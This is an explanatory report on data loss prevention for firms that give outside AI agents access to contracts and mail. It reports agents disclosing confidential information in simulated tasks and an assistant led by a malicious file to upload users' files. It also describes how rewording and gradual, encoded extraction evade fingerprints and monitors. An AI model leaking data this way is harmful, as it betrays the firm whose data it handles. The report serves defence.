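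Patterns are less useful for contracts, because nothing about the format of "£48,000" shows that it is a confidential price. Pattern-based tools also can't tell a working AWS key from an example in a manual, as *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out. They can't recognise a decoy key either, so a rule against sending out credentials might block the firm's own canary token unless the firm exempts it.

Exact data matching compares outgoing text with a table of the firm's real records, such as supplier names, bank accounts and prices. Microsoft's *Hash and upload the sensitive information source table* explains that the firm hashes the table before uploading it, so the service doesn't receive the readable values. Trellix's *Exact data matching* describes a product that lets the administrator set how many fields from one row must appear, and how close together. A rule could then ignore £48,000 on its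 own but match it when it appears near the supplier's name. The rule would probably miss the same price written as "£48k".

Document fingerprinting looks for passages of known text. Microsoft designed its version for standard forms. An organisation uploads a blank form, and the software stores a hash of its wording and looks for documents based on it. Each organisation can create only about 100 fingerprints, so the firm couldn't make one for each of its 400 contracts. It could fingerprint its own standard contract, but that wouldn't cover agreements that suppliers had drafted. The feature also can't read files that contain only images, so it would miss many scans of signed contracts.

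A classifier trained on example documents can recognise a confidential document that was not among them. Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013) warned in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* that such classifiers need many training documents, raise many false alarms, and miss a short confidential passage inside a harmless document. Newer language models have probably reduced these problems.

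Finally, a person or program can attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to a file. Checking a label is quick, and reliable if staff label files correctly. But the label is normally stored in the file's metadata rather than its text, so it is lost when an agent converts a contract to plain text.

### Where the software looks

DLP can inspect only data that passes through a place where it runs. Microsoft offers it for computers, email, stored files, Teams chats and web traffic, including traffic to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The table shows what each kind of DLP could observe if the vendor's server fetched the contracts directly from the firm's cloud storage.

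| Where DLP runs | What it can inspect | What it could observe of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's computer | Uploads, printing, and copying to a USB drive or the clipboard | Nothing after the employee has connected the agent |
| Company network or browser | Text sent to websites and AI services | Nothing, because the contracts don't cross the network |
| Mail system | New messages | Nothing, unless the agent sends mail from the firm's account |
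| Cloud storage | Stored files and how people share them | The contracts and perhaps the vendor's access to them, but not the vendor's copies |
| Built-in AI assistant | Prompts and the files the assistant uses | Nothing, because the vendor runs a different agent |

Microsoft's DLP scans new email messages but not those already stored in a mailbox or archive. According to Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference*, a policy limited to certain employees applies to mail they send but not to mail they receive. An agent that reads five years of stored mail through an API sends no messages, so it wouldn't trigger these rules.

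When a rule matches, the software can warn the user, block the transfer unless the user gives a reason for it, or block it outright. It can also quarantine stored files. Microsoft advises customers to run a new policy in simulation mode first, which shows how often it would match without enforcing it. Warnings help people who are about to make a mistake, but nobody sees a pop-up when an agent fetches files through an API.

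### Why an approved vendor gets past the rules

Many DLP rules depend on where the data is going as well as what it contains. For example, a rule may allow a contract to be sent to the firm's lawyers but not to an employee's personal mailbox. The firm made the vendor an approved destination when it gave the vendor access.

Shapira and colleagues called deliberate leaks by insiders with legitimate access the hardest to identify. They were writing about employees, but a delegated agent also has legitimate access. Raz and colleagues add that ordinary AI use and deliberate theft now go through the same interface and send data out of the company by the same route.

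Approving a destination can also allow more than the firm intended. InfoQ (2026) describes how a malicious file caused an Anthropic assistant to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The service was on the list of permitted addresses, which did not distinguish between accounts. Anthropic has since changed the design to check which session a request belongs to.

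Once the contracts arrive, any further copying happens on servers where the firm's DLP doesn't run. In *Dragos Canary Study*, McDaniel (2026) responds to the breaches at AI providers by recommending that companies stop secrets on the laptop, before any model receives them. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding passwords. The advice is good for passwords, which an agent rarely needs to read, but it doesn't protect the contracts, because the agent's task is to read them.

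Confidential information can also leave as a summary. An agent might mention one supplier's discount in a letter to another, and a filter that looks for the original wording would likely miss it. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports a claim by Cyberhaven, which sells data security software, that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks when they had permission to publish externally. Simulated tasks can make disclosure unusually tempting, so this isn't an estimate of how often it happens at work.

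### What rewording does to a fingerprint

Many fingerprinting programs divide a text into short overlapping sequences and store a hash of each one. They then hash an outgoing document the same way and count the hashes it shares with the stored text. A 400-word text, for example, has 396 overlapping five-word sequences.

Now suppose someone rewords the text by changing every fifth word. "The supplier may increase prices once each year after giving notice" might become "The supplier may increase fees once each year after sending notice". Any five consecutive words now include a changed one, so none of the 396 sequences matches, although 80% of the words are the same.

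Shorter sequences survive better:

| Words in each sequence | Sequences in the original | Still matching after rewording | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 396 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 397 | 80 | 20% |
| 3 | 398 | 160 | 40% |
| 2 | 399 | 240 | 60% |

The software finds the fewest matches when the changes are evenly spaced. If the 80 changes fell at random, each five-word sequence would have about a 33% chance of staying intact (0.8⁵), and about 130 would still match. But a thief can ask a language model for a heavier rewrite, and an honest agent's summary may contain hardly any five-word sequences from the contract.

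Practical systems often store only some of the hashes to save space. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken showed in *Winnowing* (2003) how to do this without missing long copied passages. Their program hashes every run of k characters and keeps the smallest hash in every group of w consecutive hashes. This guarantees a match for any shared passage of at least w + k − 1 characters, and on random text it keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes. If k is 50 and w is 100, the program stores about 2% of the hashes and catches every shared passage of 149 characters or more. It finds nothing in the reworded contract because the unchanged stretches are only four words long.

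Shapira and colleagues proposed a fingerprint that tolerates some rewording. It also includes sequences that skip words, and it sorts the words in each sequence alphabetically so that word order matters less. If each five-word sequence may skip one word, the 400-word text produces 1,976 sequences instead of 396. After the same rewording, 316 of them (16%) still match because they skip the changed word, compared with none of the 396.

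### Why looser matching causes false alarms

A program that accepts shorter sequences or fewer matches catches more reworded copies, but it also flags more harmless documents. Two-word sequences such as "the supplier" appear in almost every contract. Schleimer and colleagues therefore recommend sequences longer than common phrases in the language.

Even a long match can be a false alarm. In one of Shapira and colleagues' examples, a confidential email about a project's schedule and an invitation to play poker end with the same signature, so a program that fingerprints the whole confidential email could flag the invitation. Their method reduces such false alarms by ignoring sequences that also appear in a set of ordinary documents.

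Contracts have a similar problem because they reuse standard clauses. Suppose those clauses make up 60% of each of the firm's contracts, and the software flags any document that contains at least half of a fingerprinted contract. It would flag a blank template the firm sends to a new supplier. Raising the threshold to 70% would let through the template, but also half of a real contract.

In Microsoft's product, an administrator can set the threshold anywhere from 30% to 90%. Microsoft advises raising it if there are too many false alarms and lowering it if the software misses too much. A firm using the product can find false alarms by checking what the software flagged, but it may never learn about the leaks the software missed. A firm that adjusts the threshold from experience is therefore likely to raise it to get fewer alarms.

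A filter that compares meaning can catch a paraphrase. *SafeGPT* (2026) describes one that checks a prompt for patterns, then uses the surrounding words to recognise items such as project names and customer identifiers, and finally compares the prompt's meaning with internal documents. In the contract task, the agent's two-page summary is supposed to resemble the contracts in meaning, so such a filter on the vendor's output could block the work the firm ordered.

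### Monitoring the model itself

An agent can also get a secret past a text filter by encoding it. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) built a prototype that combines three ways to detect this. They assume that an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent reveal a password or key.

The prototype gives the agent honeytokens to leak. It keeps the real credentials in a separate store that only the agent's tools use, and puts realistic false ones in the text the model reads. If a false credential appears in a reply, the prototype raises an alarm. For an attacker who picks one credential at random, the chance of detection is:

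P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here k is the number of honeytokens, m is the number of real credentials visible to the model, and β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked honeytoken. In a small test, β was 1%. With nine honeytokens and one visible real credential, the chance of detection is about 89%. With no visible real credentials, it rises to 99%. The formula doesn't apply to an attacker who can tell which credential is real.

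The prototype also monitors the model's internal calculations before the model writes the first word of its reply. A language model processes text in layers, each producing thousands of numbers called activations. The monitor reads the activations in the last quarter of the layers and measures how far they are from their usual values on 500 harmless prompts, much like a z-score that combines many values. A small neural network then determines whether the model seems to be retrieving a credential for an attacker.

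In a test on the open model Qwen-7B, the monitor gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. The figure was 73% for a simple search of the output for the secret and 90% for a comparison of meaning. The monitor also remained accurate when the attacker asked for the credential in an encoded form that wasn't in its training data.

An attacker could ask the agent for one character of a secret per reply, so that no single reply looks suspicious. To catch this, the last part of the prototype estimates how many bits of information about the secret each reply reveals, keeps a running total, and blocks the conversation when the total reaches a limit, which was 10 bits in the main test. One reply can add at most about 4.1 bits, so reaching the limit takes at least three replies.

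Chauhan and Revankar tested this on 50 invented 20-turn conversations, each with four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret. The running total detected 90% of the attacks, typically at turn nine, without blocking any harmless conversation. A check for honeytokens detected 6%, and LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that examined each reply separately, detected 12%. Most of the attacks that the running total missed were short and ended before reaching the limit. An attacker could also start a new conversation to reset the total.

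The table shows results for a separate set of attacks that each used a single prompt.

| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms on harmless prompts | Needs the model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeytoken check alone | 30% | 0% | No |
| Honeytoken check and input filter | 82% | 15% | No |
| Prototype without the activation monitor | 71% | 0.8% | No |
| Activation monitor alone | 88% | 1.5% | Yes |
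| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% | Yes |

These are good results for a system that adds about 16 milliseconds to each reply, but Chauhan and Revankar describe them as preliminary. They used a small set of synthetic conversations and didn't test whether a monitor trained on one model works on another. The prototype also doesn't check the structured requests that agents send to their tools, where agents often use credentials.

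The firm couldn't run the activation monitor on the vendor's agent, because it has no access to the model. If the vendor rents its model from another company, the vendor probably can't see the activations either. Even the version without the monitor has to check each reply, and the firm may receive only the finished summary. The prototype could help an honest vendor protect its agent from outside attackers, but Chauhan and Revankar exclude a malicious model provider from the threats it addresses. The prototype also looks for credentials, not supplier prices.

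### DLP controls for AI assistants

DLP is better at preventing mistakes. In March 2023, Samsung employees pasted confidential source code and other material into ChatGPT, as Raz and colleagues recount, and the company responded by banning generative AI services. DLP on the employees' computers could have warned them or blocked the paste. Microsoft's *Data loss prevention overview* says the product is meant to prevent accidental rather than intentional sharing, and that a determined user will find another way to send the data.

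Accidental leaks may be common. In a survey by BlackFog, 47% of security leaders said they had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools (Coker, 2026, *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too*). It also found that companies have little visibility into what employees share with AI tools, even approved ones. BlackFog sells software to stop data theft, so it has an interest in a high figure.

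DLP can also stop an assistant from using a file in the first place. Microsoft added several controls of this kind to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and 2026:

- Early in 2025, it introduced a policy that keeps the contents of files with chosen sensitivity labels out of Copilot's answers. Microsoft notes that the files can still appear as citations.
- Microsoft (2025) extended the policy to labelled emails, but only those dated 1 January 2025 or later.
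- Microsoft (2025) announced a check for sensitive data in the prompts that users type, with a preview in November 2025 and a general release from late March 2026.
- Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* describes an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever people store them, including on their own computers. Microsoft planned to start introducing it in mid-April 2026.

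The policy for labelled files fills a gap that labels alone leave. Office365ITPros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) explains that a label can stop Copilot from using a protected file's contents, but not from finding the file through metadata such as its title.

These controls depend on Microsoft's software working correctly, and in early 2026 it didn't. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled as confidential even though customers had policies to prevent it. Microsoft first identified the bug on 21 January and was distributing a fix by 10 February. In a test after the fix, described in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Copilot could find a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" but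 refused to disclose its contents.

The firm shouldn't expect an outside vendor's agent to follow a policy written for Copilot. In a February 2026 online discussion of an event Perina posted, a Microsoft employee explained that a sensitivity label won't stop someone uploading a file to another company's AI tool. If the label also encrypts the file, the tool can't read it, and DLP on the user's computer can block the upload. Encryption is more useful to the firm because the vendor's server collects the files without going through an employee's computer. The firm could encrypt its payroll files and board papers and leave the 400 contracts readable, but it would have to check that the agent's credential doesn't let it decrypt the protected files.

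A company that builds its own agents can inspect much more. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that sends prompts to outside models through its own gateway. For uses that involve sensitive data, the gateway checks each prompt with pattern rules and a detection model that runs inside the company. Each use has its own policy because some teams can tolerate more false alarms than others. Detection is never perfect, so according to the paper this "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing" that no sensitive value gets out.

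The contract firm could use this design by running the agent itself and renting only the model. Its software would then read the contracts, remove supplier names and bank details, and send the remaining text to the model. The firm would have to maintain the software, which is part of the work it hoped to avoid by hiring a vendor. The model provider could still copy whatever text it received.

### Giving the agent less to copy

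The firm can also limit the damage by reducing what the agent can read. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation of how it isolates its own agents: "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". This holds whether the threat is a user, an attacker or the model itself, and it applies to contracts as well as credentials.

The easiest change is to give the vendor a separate folder. If the credential opens only the 400 contracts instead of a shared drive of 12,000 files, the vendor can copy about 97% fewer files. The firm could reduce the exposure further by sending only the clauses it has questions about. If renewal and liability terms take up two pages of each ten-page contract, the vendor receives 800 pages instead of 4,000, and gets bank details or prices only if they appear on those pages.

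For Microsoft's Copilot, Office365ITPros recommends restricted content discovery, a setting that can protect whole SharePoint sites at once. It limits what Copilot can find but doesn't change who has permission to open the files, so an outside vendor's agent still needs a narrower credential.

Shorter access helps too. Suppose the firm adds five contracts to the folder each week. A credential that lasts a year would expose another 260 contracts unrelated to the original task, while one that expires after an afternoon would probably expose none. An intruder who stole the expired credential from the vendor in November couldn't use it to read anything. An agent that sorts mail every day needs continuing access, but the firm could still limit it to recent messages or one mailbox.

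These limits don't detect whether anyone copied the contracts, but they work even if the vendor is dishonest and no alarm goes off. That makes them a better first step than DLP for most delegated work. But they can make the agent's answers worse. If an amendment on page nine changes the liability limit on page four, an agent that receives only page four will report the wrong limit. The firm could test for this by having a lawyer read 20 of the contracts in full and comparing the lawyer's findings with the agent's.
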